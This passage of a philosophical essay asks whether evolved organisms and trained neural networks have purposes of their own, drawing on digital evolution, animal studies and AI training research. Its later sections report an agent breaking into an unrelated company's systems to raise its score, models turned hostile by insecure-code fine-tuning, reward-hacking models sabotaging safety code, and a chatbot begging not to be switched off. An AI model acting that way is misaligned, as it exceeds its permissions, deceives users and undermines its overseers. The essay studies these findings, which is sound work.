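A neutral shadow for Watson's experiment would keep the grid, the mutation rules and the number of parents, but choose the parents at random. If memory nodes were just as common in the shadow, selection would not be needed to explain them, whereas drift and biased mutation would be poor explanations if the nodes were much more common in the original. Each new system needs its own shadow, which makes it hard to compare different systems. Rechtsteiner and Bedau therefore devised a simple general model of neutral evolution to use instead.

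The comparison would show that selection mattered, but not why it favoured the nodes. Lenski and colleagues addressed this by calculating how fit their organisms would have been without the reward for EQU. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that completed it would have been harmful without that reward. Those mutations did damage elsewhere in the organism and were beneficial only because they produced EQU. On Millikan's account of functions, this is the kind of evidence needed to say what a part is for.

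### Crossing histories and architectures

The same behaviour can have several explanations. *Generative models of living development* gives the example of an animal that avoids something, which might be due to fear, a rigid habit or difficulty moving. The paper proposes telling such explanations apart by studying the animal's history, testing it in new situations, and disturbing it to see how it recovers.

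To find out where a goal came from, a researcher can vary architecture and history independently. Suppose we evolve Watson's networks and Avida-style programs in his grid, some of each under his score and some with the score reversed. If both kinds of agent come to pursue whatever their score rewarded, the goal depends on the history of selection. If the networks pursue benefits under both scores, something in their architecture must favour benefits. A researcher who tested only networks under the original score could not tell these two results apart.

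Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues did the first half of such an experiment in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats* (2014). They evolved animats with the same starting architecture in four versions of the falling-block task, running each version 50 times. The starting architecture therefore could not explain why the versions that required more memory led to more integrated brains. The repeated runs also showed how much the results varied when only the random numbers changed.

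When Pontes and colleagues removed the instruction for stepping back, organisms evolved combinations of other instructions that did the same job. In another version, they cut the organisms' memory from 26 numbers to two, with no significant effect on how often relearning evolved. The strategies therefore did not depend on those features of the researchers' design, though they might have depended on others.

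### Keeping records at scale

A complete record of Watson's experiment would be small by present standards. With 100 agents in each of 4,000 generations, there would be 400,000 agents to store, including those that left no offspring. If each agent's network took 100 numbers of eight bytes, the record would take about 320 megabytes.

Larger experiments usually keep less of the ancestry record. Software that tracks ancestry directly normally deletes extinct lines to save memory, as Singhvi, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Scalable Trie Building Algorithm for High-Throughput Phyloanalysis of Wafer-Scale Digital Evolution*. This removes the failures that a selection history has to include. Ferguson and Lalejini get around the problem for programs that repeat exactly when given the same random seed. They first run the experiment without detailed records, then rerun the interesting populations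 with recording switched on.

This remedy fails when a run cannot be repeated exactly. *Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) describes evolution on a chip with about 880,000 processors, which exchange organisms without waiting for one another. One experiment ran a population of 226 million for 5 million generations in about ten minutes, or more than a quadrillion organisms in all. Moreno and colleagues consider a complete record impractical at this scale and kept about 1.1 billion genomes, or one organism in a million.

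To reconstruct the ancestry of such a sample, researchers put markers in the genomes. Each newborn organism inherits its parent's markers and gets a new random one, and later markers overwrite some earlier ones to save space. *Downstream* (2025) is software that decides which markers to keep. If two organisms have the same markers up to a certain generation and different ones after it, their lines probably separated around then. The date is approximate because a marker may be a single bit, and two unrelated bits match half the time.

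Singhvi and colleagues rebuilt family trees of a billion genomes in less than three hours each, using 614 to 693 gigabytes of memory. They checked the method on small populations whose true ancestry they had recorded. For groups of three organisms, they checked whether the true and reconstructed trees showed the same two as closest relatives. The error averaged about 2% with 64 one-bit markers and 37% with eight.

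A tree of this kind shows which organisms were related, but not what each ancestor did or which mutations changed it. Researchers can replay evolution only from the organisms they saved. Still, even a rough tree can reveal an unintended effect of the set-up. Moreno and colleagues noticed that many lines of descent had travelled from the bottom of the chip to the top. This pointed to a small imbalance in how organisms migrated between processors, which they then corrected.

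### Causes and ownership

Suppose we had a perfect record of one organism that relearns and now turns left whenever it meets the number 37. The record would include the researchers' penalty for visiting empty cells, the ancestors that evolved to retreat from those cells, and the mutation that connected this retreat to memory. It would also include the moment the organism turned right at 37 and found nothing there. All of these helped cause it to turn left now.

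Samuel could accept the whole record and still say that any purpose the organism has comes from rules the researchers wrote. Millikan could point to what the ancestors' behaviour did for them, and Dretske to the organism's own wrong turn. They disagree about which kind of cause makes a purpose the organism's own, and more entries in the record would not settle that.

*Generative models of living development* offers one way to decide, by giving four conditions for saying that something functions as a concern of an artificial system. That thing must help maintain the system's working organisation, affect what the system does in several areas, leave the system vulnerable when somebody disturbs it, and be open to change through the system's own history. Records could help establish the last condition, but the other three require tests of the system as it is now. The organism on the trail would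 probably fail the first condition, because its score affected how fast its offspring ran but not whether the organism itself stayed in working order.

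## Why the origin of purpose is harder to trace in living things

A squirrel that buries a nut in October and eats it in January behaves at least as purposively as any organism in Avida. Grey squirrels even dig and cover empty holes when another squirrel is watching. But nobody recorded the squirrel's ancestors the way the software recorded those of a digital organism, which is much of why Watson's requirement is daunting for biological objects.

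Behaviour rarely fossilises. Palaeontologists have found dinosaurs that died sitting on their eggs, but such a fossil preserves only one posture on one occasion. Researchers cannot test whether the animal would have returned to its nest after being moved, and the surroundings it lived in no longer exist.

Living animals are much easier to study, but several processes have shaped them and can leave the same traces. Heyes gives an example in *Four Routes of Cognitive Evolution*. Many workers in the ancient Chinese silk industry had fingernails with zigzag ends, which they used to tease out the fibres. Most plausibly, the workers learned that such nails were useful and clipped them into shape, but selection could in principle have favoured people with a mutation for serrated nails. Someone who saw only the nails could not tell which had happened.

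### Five kinds of evidence

In 1990 the philosopher Robert Brandon described what an ideally complete explanation of an adaptation would include. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, sets out his five kinds of evidence. For burying nuts, they would be roughly as follows:

| Kind of evidence | What it would be for burying nuts | What biologists can usually get |
|---|---|---|
| Selection on the trait | Squirrels that buried nuts left more offspring because they did so | Counts of survivors and offspring in living populations, but none for ancestors |
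| An ecological explanation | Burying helped because, for example, winter food was scarce and thieves emptied larger stores | Field studies of present conditions and patchy knowledge of past ones |
| Heritability | Squirrels resemble their parents in how they bury nuts, for genetic reasons | Breeding studies, which are slow and must allow for what the young learn |
| Population structure | How much ancestral groups interbred, and how selection differed from place to place | Rough estimates from the DNA of living squirrels |
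| Trait polarity | Whether burying nuts singly is older or newer in the family than keeping one large store | Comparisons with living relatives |

With enough effort, biologists could fill most of the gaps in the evidence about living squirrels, but gaps about their ancestors are harder to fill. On Brandon's view, an explanation that lacks some of this evidence shows only how the trait could have arisen.

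The origin of purpose is often easier to trace in plants and bodily traits. Olson and Arroyo-Santos (2015), in *How to Study Adaptation (and Why to Do It That Way)*, describe an unusually thorough study of jewelweed, whose flowers hold nectar in a tubular spur. Some spurs were almost straight and others curled right round, and offspring tended to resemble their parents. Hummingbirds stayed longer at flowers with spurs that curled more, and carried away more of their pollen. The study measured variation, heritability and a likely advantage in one living population.

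Olson and Arroyo-Santos argue that even the best explanations of adaptations assume variation, heritability and differences in fitness in populations that nobody observed. Biologists accept these assumptions because, if true, they would explain the data well. This reasoning is riskiest when the trait is the only evidence. Giraffes may have long necks because their ancestors could reach high leaves, or because males with longer necks won fights over females. Living giraffes use their necks for both feeding and fighting, so the necks alone don't favour either explanation.

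Population structure can change the explanation for how a trait arose. In *One Kind of Adaptationism*, Novick discusses a species made up of partly separate groups. By chance, one group becomes less fit. Selection then improves its members until they are fitter than the other groups, and migration spreads the improvement through the species. In a single population where the best variant was already present, selection alone would have produced the same final animals. In Avida, researchers could see that a harmful mutation had preceded EQU because they had the organisms from before and after the mutation. A biologist with only the final animals would have no such evidence.

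Human purposes are among the hardest cases. In *Evolutionary Psychology as Maladapted Psychology*, Mason reviews a book by Robert Richardson, who uses Brandon's list to argue that evolutionary psychologists lack the right evidence about human thinking. Mason points out that Brandon expected any actual explanation to fall short of the ideal, so falling short does not refute an explanation. But psychological traits leave little trace in the fossil record. Living relatives may not help much either, because, according to *Historical Evidence and Human Adaptations*, our closest relatives differ too much from us in many of the traits that interest psychologists.

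Even all five kinds of evidence might not reveal what an animal was trying to do. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) gives the example of some freshwater plankton that move up and down during the day in a way that keeps the light around them fairly constant, which experimenters can confirm with lamps. But selection probably favoured the movement for something that goes along with the light level, such as safety from predators. In that case, the lamp experiments reveal the plankton's goal, a certain brightness, but only evidence about past selection could establish that the movement's function is to avoid being eaten.

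### By-products

A trait may also have no selection history of its own. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, criticised biologists for dividing an organism into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each. The spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces below the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Resting a dome on round arches always produces spaces of this shape, though the mosaics in them fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces to hold them.

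Burying nuts also has by-products. Squirrels fail to recover some of the nuts, and a few of these grow into trees that may feed later squirrels. Squirrels almost certainly don't bury nuts in order to plant forests, but it would be easy to make up a story in which they do. Gould and Lewontin also complained that when a trait turned out to be imperfect, adaptationists could call it the best compromise between competing demands. If every imperfection can be explained this way, no observation of the trait can count against selection.

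In *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (1983), the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued that biologists should try to explain a trait by selection before they attribute it to chance, because nobody can prove that something happened by chance. He added that asking what things are for has led to discoveries. William Harvey, for example, discovered the circulation of the blood partly by asking why veins have valves.

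This is good advice about what to investigate first, but a biologist who follows it will probably stop at the first adaptive explanation that fits. Harvey could check his answer by watching which way the blood moved, but there are far fewer ways to check a theory about the function of an ancestor's behaviour.

Schmitt and Pilcher (2004), in *Evaluating evidence of psychological adaptation*, expect psychological adaptations to be substantially functional and to help people survive and reproduce. This is reasonable for something as elaborate as a squirrel's way of storing food, which would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But they acknowledge that the expectation becomes problematic in modern technological societies, where people live very differently from their ancestors.

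Elber-Dorozko extends the warning about by-products to the brain in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*. Neuroscientists often train an artificial network to perform a task and compare it with a brain. In one well-known case, a network trained to classify objects predicted nearly half the variation in the activity of individual neurons in a visual area of monkeys' brains. A common explanation for such matches is that evolution and learning optimised the brain for a similar task. Elber-Dorozko objects that not every brain function results from its own optimising process.

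She imagines a scientist who finds a light bulb, notices that it gives off heat, and models it as a radiator. Both warm up when connected to electricity, but the scientist has missed that the bulb's heat is a side effect of producing light. Similarly, people can play chess, but natural selection did not adapt their brains for it. Other capacities may be too specific or too broad to have had their own optimising process.

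Playing chess to win is a clear purpose. If Elber-Dorozko is right, it has no selection history, so even perfect records would not reveal one. It would be better to examine the player's years of practice and the history of whatever older abilities that practice drew on.

### Raising animals without an experience

One way to separate learning from inheritance is to raise an animal without the experience that might have taught it a behaviour. If the behaviour still appears, that experience was not necessary. Darwin regarded such behaviour as instinct. *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* quotes his description of instinctive actions as ones that very young animals can perform without experience and "without their knowing for what purpose".

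The Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised red squirrels alone on liquid food, in cages with bare floors, so they never handled a nut, dug in soil or saw another squirrel bury anything. When he later gave them nuts, they ate some and then began to store the rest. A squirrel would carry a nut to a corner, scratch at the floor, push the nut down with its snout, and make covering movements with its forepaws, although there was no earth to cover it with.

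The squirrels could not have learned this sequence by imitation or by practising with nuts. Heyes calls this kind of evidence "poverty of the stimulus", meaning that experience alone could not have produced the behaviour. This evidence supports an inherited source but also suggests that the sequence was not very purposive. A squirrel whose goal was to hide the nut should have noticed that the nut was still in plain view and tried something else. The more flexible parts of storing food, such as choosing a good place or deceiving a thief, might depend on experiences these squirrels never had.

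An experiment like this excludes only the experiences that the experimenter removed. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman made this objection in 1953, and Gilbert Gottlieb's later work with ducks illustrates it. Mallard ducklings that hatch in an incubator, without ever having heard a mother, prefer a mallard's call to a chicken's. This preference depends on earlier experience, although it looks unlearned. Ducklings peep inside the egg, and when Gottlieb isolated embryos and prevented them from making any sound, they did not show the normal preference after hatching. They had needed to hear duckling calls, even though these sound quite different from the mother's.

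The squirrel experiment narrows down the possible sources of one part of the burying behaviour, but it provides little of the evidence on Brandon's list. It doesn't show that differences in burying run in families, or that selection favoured burying because it provided winter food.

### Frozen bacteria

To get a record close to that of a digital organism, biologists have had to use creatures that reproduce quickly and survive freezing. In 1988 Richard Lenski, who later worked on the Avida study of EQU, started 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from nearly identical ancestors. Each day, researchers transfer 1% of every population to fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold. That growth takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100), so the populations go through roughly 2,400 generations a year. Every 500 generations, the researchers freeze a sample of bacteria that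 they can later revive.

The liquid contains a small amount of glucose as food, and citrate, which helps the bacteria take up iron. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and for years none of the populations did. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria that could feed on it appeared in one population.

Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested whether the ability needed a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or a mutation that was useful only because of earlier ones in the same population. They replayed evolution from bacteria frozen at different points in that population's history and reported the results in 2008.

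The researchers ran three sets of replays, with 72, 340 and 2,800 cultures. The ability to use citrate evolved again in 4, 5 and 8 of them, or 17 of 3,212 altogether. All 17 cultures came from bacteria frozen at generation 20,000 or later. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples taken in the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that by generation 20,000 at least one earlier mutation had made the ability more likely to evolve.

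Sequencing later showed how the bacteria had acquired the ability to use citrate. A stretch of DNA had been copied, which put a gene for bringing citrate into the cell under the control of a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Researchers then had the ancestors, the surroundings, the genetics and the order of events, which is nearly everything on Brandon's list. Lenski had supplied the citrate but had not set its use as a goal.

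The replays measured the odds under that experiment's conditions. In 2016 another group, which selected much more directly for citrate use, reported 46 citrate-using mutants of *E. coli*, some of which appeared in as few as 12 generations. A history can therefore be necessary for an ability to evolve under some conditions but not others.

### Rebuilt proteins

When no frozen samples of an ancestor exist, biologists can sometimes reconstruct individual proteins from it. They compare the sequence of a protein in many living species, arrange the species in a family tree, and use a statistical model of how proteins change to calculate the most probable sequence in a common ancestor. They then make a gene for the ancestral protein, put it into living cells and test what the protein does.

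Joseph Thornton and his colleagues used this method on receptors, proteins that respond to hormones. They rebuilt one from an ancestor that lived more than 400 million years ago and found that it responded to aldosterone, although that hormone appeared much later. Selection could not have favoured the receptor for responding to a hormone that did not yet exist, so this response was probably a by-product of responding to an older hormone with a similar structure. Gould and Lewontin warned about this sort of by-product, and the biologists could identify it because they had a good estimate of when the receptor and the hormone had each arisen.

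The group also traced how a descendant of this receptor came to respond to cortisol instead. Two changes in the protein together switched which hormone it responded to most strongly. Further changes completed the switch, but they would have disabled the receptor if earlier mutations, which had little effect when they occurred, had not made it more stable. The reconstructed sequence is only the most probable one, so the researchers have to check whether plausible alternatives behave the same way.

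These methods succeed partly because the two traits are simple, and neither is purposive. A receptor either responds to a hormone or does not, so researchers can test it in a dish without the animal it came from. Citrate-using bacteria take in food from a shaken flask, where they don't need to search for it or get around obstacles.

Food storing in squirrels depends on many genes, a brain that develops and learns, and an environment that includes winters and animals that steal food. Even with an ancestral squirrel's complete DNA sequence, we would not know what that squirrel did when another was watching. We also could not replay its evolution, because 31,500 generations at one a year would take 31,500 years.

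### Why animals get credit without a record

People say that a squirrel wants its nut without evidence of where that purpose came from, and they may simply be projecting human purposes onto it. Okasha considers whether biologists do the same in several of the ways they speak of goals. For example, they may say that female rats kill malformed offspring because the rats know the young won't survive and don't want to waste resources on them. Explaining the behaviour this way may help biologists work out what selection favoured even if rats have no such thoughts.

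Another possible answer is that people don't need a record for wild animals because these animals have no designer. Watson wanted to rule out the possibility that a system's purpose came from its programmer, but a wild squirrel never had a programmer.

*Genitum, Non Factum*, a university web page, compares an animal with a tumbling toy that seems to act on its own. Both display goal-directed behaviour, and we can tell them apart only by referring to an engineer who isn't present. Soto and colleagues conclude more firmly that any agency a machine appears to have reflects that of the humans who created it, whereas organisms have a history of reproduction and must keep finding food and avoiding predators.

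The missing designer would also explain why weaker evidence can be enough for animals. Pearson recounts that the philosopher William Dray, who introduced the idea of explaining how something could possibly have happened, thought such an explanation was meant to "rebut the presumption that it could not have happened". It may be enough to show that selection and learning could have produced a squirrel's behaviour, because there is no designer who could have produced it instead. If an agent evolved in somebody's program, we need to know what actually happened, since the programmer could also have produced its behaviour.

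This answer assumes that natural selection is not itself a designer of the relevant kind, which Dennett would dispute. It also rules out only design as an explanation. The absence of a designer doesn't establish that a system has a purpose, since a river has no designer and isn't trying to reach the sea. The squirrel must still pass behavioural tests like Watson's, and we need other evidence to decide whether its purpose came from selection or learning.

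The absence of a designer may be a good reason to credit animals with their own purposes, but it is probably not why people do so. For centuries, most Europeans believed that God had designed every animal, and most of them still took it for granted that a hungry dog wanted its dinner. They must have relied on something else, such as the dog's resemblance to themselves or its obvious need for food.

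The difference between animals and machines also shrinks when people breed or train the animal. A guide dog stops at a kerb because a trainer taught it to. The dog may be trying to keep its owner safe, or it may only want the praise it used to get for stopping. It might be carrying out the trainer's purpose, and a record of its training would help us decide whether it is, as it would with a machine.

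In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) instead look for what all active agents have in common, whether evolved, engineered or a mixture of the two. They judge goal-based descriptions by whether people can test them and use them to discover new capabilities. This approach could show that the guide dog has a goal and how flexibly the dog pursues it, but it would leave open how much of that goal the trainer supplied.

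## Neural networks trained by their makers

A guide dog's trainer rewards certain behaviour, and the dog's brain changes in whatever way produces it. Engineers who train a neural network have far more control, since they choose its architecture, its data and the rule for updating its weights. But they don't choose the resulting weights either, so nobody at an AI company wrote the mechanism by which its chatbot answers a question.

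Most networks learn by gradient descent. The engineers define a loss, a number that gets higher the worse the network does. After each batch of examples, a program works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weight accordingly:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

Here w is a weight, L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as w increases, and η sets the size of the step. A large language model goes through this process mainly during pretraining, when it learns to predict text. It gives a probability p to every possible next word, and the loss is −log₂ p for the word that comes next. If a model gives "mat" a probability of 1/4 after "The cat sat on the", the loss is 2 bits. If new weights raise the probability to 1/2, the loss falls to 1 bit.

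### Training as a history of selection

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat training as a form of artificial selection. Weights that reduce errors persist, much as traits that increase fitness do, so the function of a set of weights is whatever it did to lower the loss. They grant that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss. They don't think the difference matters, because both processes set a goal and distinguish normal from abnormal ways of pursuing it.

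The difference matters more for Watson's question. His score affected only which agents reproduced, but in gradient descent the loss determines how each weight changes, so the makers' standard affects the mechanism more directly. Still, a loss for predicting text does not describe any mechanism, so it is no easier to accuse the engineers of secretly specifying one than it was to accuse Watson.

Training also avoids Sober's objection that selection can't explain why a particular individual has a trait. The network that predicts text well is the same one that predicted it badly at first, and its own errors led to the change. In this respect, training is closer to what happened to Garcia's rats than to the cuckoo's ancestors.

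Goldstein and Levinstein's best example is a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on the board game Othello. The model was given only lists of moves, such as F5 D6 C3, and learned to predict the next one. Li and colleagues then trained separate classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers edited the activity that encoded a square, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. The model had therefore acquired an internal record of the board and was using it, although its training data included no description of the board.

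A critic can object that this record's only function is to predict text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that keeping track of the world can be a means of predicting text, in which case training would favour both. That is plausible for Othello, where the list of moves determines the board. But a list of sentences about cats doesn't determine the state of any cat, so it is harder to show that a model's inner states have the function of tracking cats and not just the word "cat".

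### What human raters add

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) look for that function in a later stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. After pretraining, developers usually have people rate a model's answers, then adjust the weights so that the model gives more answers like those rated highly.

Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and if selection or learning favoured the state for carrying that information. A language model is linked to the world only indirectly, through what people have written, but we are linked to Aristotle indirectly too. When raters reward true answers, states that carry information about the world persist because they carry it. They stress that a system could meet both conditions without having a mind or understanding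 anything.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that this makes intentionality depend too much on a relatively minor stage of training. Language models could write impressive text before developers trained them on human ratings, so it would be odd if the ratings were what gave them intentionality.

A small change can matter a great deal on a historical theory, though. The franchise-holder in Panama gave the vending machine a new function without changing anything inside it. The objection is stronger against the claim that the ratings explain the mechanism. If pretraining had already produced the states that carry information about the world, the ratings may explain why those states persist but not how they arose.

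In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) makes a different objection, that the model's history of selection depends on the raters for its connection to the world. A frog whose brain mistakes shadows for flies goes hungry whatever anyone thinks of its performance, but a chatbot that gives a false answer gets a low rating only if the rater notices.

When human raters set the standard of success, training will favour a popular myth if most of them believe it. But taking the standard from raters may not stop the model's states from being about the world, since children also learn many words by being corrected. Some training doesn't use raters at all. A developer can reward a model for writing a program that passes a set of automated tests, although somebody still has to choose the tests.

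In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary of their argument, the reader Wojciech Kryszak asked how a fine-tuned model differs from an industrial controller, which is like a more complex thermostat. Engineers also adjust a controller until its internal states guide it successfully, and people judge success in both cases. One answer is that the controller's engineers know what each setting does, while a language model's developers usually don't know what its weights do. That would make the model's mechanism less derived than the controller's, but it wouldn't make the model's standard of success any less derived.

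### Goals that come from reward

If training can give parts of a network functions, it might also give the whole network a goal. Butlin thinks this depends on the kind of training. His example of a network without a goal is AlexNet, which learned in 2012 to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning, in which a program compares the network's answer for each picture with the correct label and adjusts the weights. AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for action, since an inner pattern came to cause the answer "panda" because it correlated with pictures of pandas. But Butlin doesn't think AlexNet was trying to do anything. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture it saw next, so it could not learn to give an answer for the sake of what would follow.

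In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward, and then faces a situation that its action has helped to bring about. DQN, which learned to play Atari video games, received the image on the screen and the change in the score. It had to learn that some moves earn nothing at once but make later points possible. It did this by estimating the value Q of each action a in each situation s, and correcting the estimate in proportion to the error

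R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose that opening a door earns no reward, but the system has already learned that the best action in the room behind it is worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the system currently values opening the door at 0, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The system raises that value and comes to open the door because of what that leads to. Butlin holds that a system has a goal if it acquired its behaviour through learning that is sensitive to consequences in this way.

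On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on its history. Somebody could use supervised learning to train a second network to copy what DQN does in every situation. The copy would play just as well, but Butlin denies that it would be an agent, because its training compared its moves with DQN's and ignored their consequences. DQN itself would still be an agent after its engineers had switched off its learning. He also denies that pretraining alone makes a language model an agent, since the words it predicts during training don't affect the text it sees next. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks, such as repairing software, and this training could meet his conditions.

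One can object, as with a hand-wired copy of one of Watson's agents, that systems that behave identically should have the same status. The greater limitation for Watson's question is that Butlin explains when a system has a goal, but not when the goal is its own. Each game's designers decided what scored points, and DQN's engineers decided to use those points as the reward.

### Designers, users and the chain of intention

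In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) list three possibilities for an AI system's purpose: it might come from the designers' intentions, it might come from whatever promotes the system's own survival or the nearest equivalent for a program, or it might belong to the people and the system together. They don't choose one, but suggest preferring whichever would give the people who interpret the system the most knowledge. This may be a sensible way to interpret a credit-scoring program, but it can't establish whether a purpose is the program's own, because the answer could change with what its interpreters wanted to know.

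Cappelen and Dever also describe a bank whose programmer trains a network to predict which borrowers will default, then retrains it to minimise the cost of its mistakes, and finally gives it feedback only on the bank's overall finances. Profits rise, but nobody now knows what the network looks for in a loan application. We could say that it looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances, but Cappelen and Dever point out that if a human adviser described his method that way, we would think he was holding something back. The bank's aim explains why he looks for certain features, but not which features they are. Similarly, the programmer can know exactly how the network's success is measured without knowing what it has learned to pursue.

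*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 proposal, defines functions without reference to training history. On this account, a system has the function of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that thing. A part of the system has the function of doing whatever it contributes, even if people don't know about the part. For example, Roman concrete lasted well in seawater because minerals in it formed plates that resist cracking, so the minerals had the function of forming those plates even though the Romans didn't know about them. A chatbot that people use to answer factual questions has that function even if its developers trained it only to predict text.

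This account suits engineers who want to know why a model is failing at its present job. But it makes every function of an AI system depend on somebody's purposes, so it rules out answering yes to Watson's question from the start. It also has awkward results when people use one system in conflicting ways. If a company deploys a chatbot to give honest advice and a swindler uses it to write fraudulent letters, the same inner state could be working properly for one and failing for the other.

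Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, traces intention through five layers. People choose the objective, the training data and methods, the setting in which the system operates, the instructions that users type, and how to respond when something goes wrong. Even when a system learns something its makers didn't want, Hilbert attributes the result to human intentions interacting with the training environment. One of his examples is an AI agent that its operators ran on a test of hacking ability without its usual safeguards. Over 4.5 days and about 17,600 actions, the agent broke into an unrelated company's systems to raise the score it had been asked to achieve, though nobody had asked it to break in.

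Hilbert makes a good case that companies can't escape legal responsibility by pointing to a system's unpredictability. His argument is weaker as an account of whose purpose a system has because, like Samuel's reply to Wiener, it applies to every system that people make. He compares developers to parents, who may have to pay for damage their child causes, but parents can be responsible for what a child does without the child's purposes being theirs.

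Hilbert thinks the chain would break only if a system could rewrite its objective in a way nobody could trace to earlier human input. Haidemariam (2026), in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, claims that AI agents already generate and revise goals by evaluating themselves. An agent that drops one plan and adopts another may be doing this, or it may be following a standard for good plans that it acquired in training. To tell which, we would have to know where the standard came from.

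### Purposes borrowed from authors

Watson had to rule out the programmer as the source of his agents' purposes. A language model's purposes could also come from the millions of people whose writing it learned from, nearly all of whom were trying to do something, such as sell a car, win an argument or comfort a friend. To predict the next sentence of a letter begging for more time to pay the rent, a model has to continue the plea. If a chatbot later begs somebody not to switch it off, the plea may come from its developers, from the people who wrote such letters, or from something that arose in the model's own history. Watson's agents could not have picked up a purpose this way, because their grid contained no human writing.

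Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to explain how a model's sentences could have purposes even if the model has none. On that theory, words and grammatical forms have functions because of what their past uses did for speakers and hearers. Pretraining text records such uses, and a model reproduces the words partly because of those uses, so its sentences could inherit functions from human speakers. This explains what a sentence is for, but not why the model produced that sentence rather than another.

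The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald (2024) considered the view that a language model is like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and adds no meaning of its own. Even a new sentence might fit this view, since it could borrow its meaning from the human sentences that the model drew on. Names for new things are harder to explain this way. Suppose a model sorts through a box of unsigned letters, infers that one person wrote nine of them, and names that person "Scribe B". No author in the training data used this name for that person, so the model can't have borrowed the reference.

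Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. One solution is that the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, including an intention to use the name for that person. They point out that some philosophers attribute such states to anything whose behaviour the states explain well, and that very simple creatures could qualify. A defender of the library view might answer that the user who reads "Scribe B" gives the name its reference. That answer is less convincing if the model uses the name correctly for hours before anyone reads it. But historians already name unknown authors, so the model could have picked up the purpose of doing so from them, even if the reference is new.

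Learning from human writing also weakens behavioural evidence. In a 2023 essay, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discussed tests for sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain. Experimenters have found that hermit crabs abandon a poor shell after a weaker electric shock than it takes to make them leave a good one. This suggests that the crabs are weighing something unpleasant against something they value, and they can't have learned to do this from descriptions of pain. A language model has learned from many descriptions of people in pain, so it can reproduce the signs of sentience whether or not it feels anything.

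Suppose a sentient animal would pass a test for sentience 90% of the time and an insentient one 10% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds of sentience by 9. If a sentient language model would also pass 90% of the time, but an insentient one would pass 85% of the time because it had learned what people say, a pass multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. Similarly, a chatbot's statement that it wants something tells us very little about whether it has purposes unless we can find out what it would have said without the human examples.

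### Goals that nobody intended

What a network pursues is easier to distinguish from what its makers intended when the two lead to different behaviour. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. They trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

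The engineers' standard was unchanged, since only the coin earned a reward. Training had produced the mechanism for running and jumping, but the agent converged on reaching the end of the level, which nobody had meant it to pursue for its own sake. This unintended goal still depended on the researchers' design, because they had always put the coin at the end. When they placed the coin at random in as few as 2% of the training levels, agents became much more likely to go for it. As with the alternating food in Ellefsen's experiment, the designers had unintentionally supplied a regularity.

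A later experiment varied the agent's history while keeping the design fixed. Karolis Ramanauskas and Özgür Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in a simple maze, then made them choose between an object that matched its colour and another that matched its shape. Agents whose training differed only in the random seed could have different preferences. This is good evidence that the training procedure did not fully determine the goal. But the rest may not have come from anything worth calling the agent's own, since the seed affects the starting weights and the order of the agent's experiences, and chance differences in either could have changed the preference.

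In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found a related effect when they trained the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure computer code without warning the user. The trained model expressed hostile views, such as that AI should enslave people, or gave harmful advice in about 20% of its answers to selected questions unrelated to code. The original model never did. In the control examples, the user asked for the same kind of insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become hostile.

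The training examples never mentioned enslaving anybody, and the control shows that the code alone didn't cause the change. A likely explanation is that pretraining had taught the model what sort of character secretly sabotages people's work, and the new examples made it act more like that character. If so, the model learned its hostility from human writing, though nobody intended it to.

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result later that year with reinforcement learning. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then rewarded it for passing tests that it could cheat on. The model learned to cheat, and when they then asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its other misbehaviour by 75–90%, although it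 still cheated. The reward was the same in both cases, so knowing the reward would not have been enough to predict what else the model would do.

### Taking texts out of the training data

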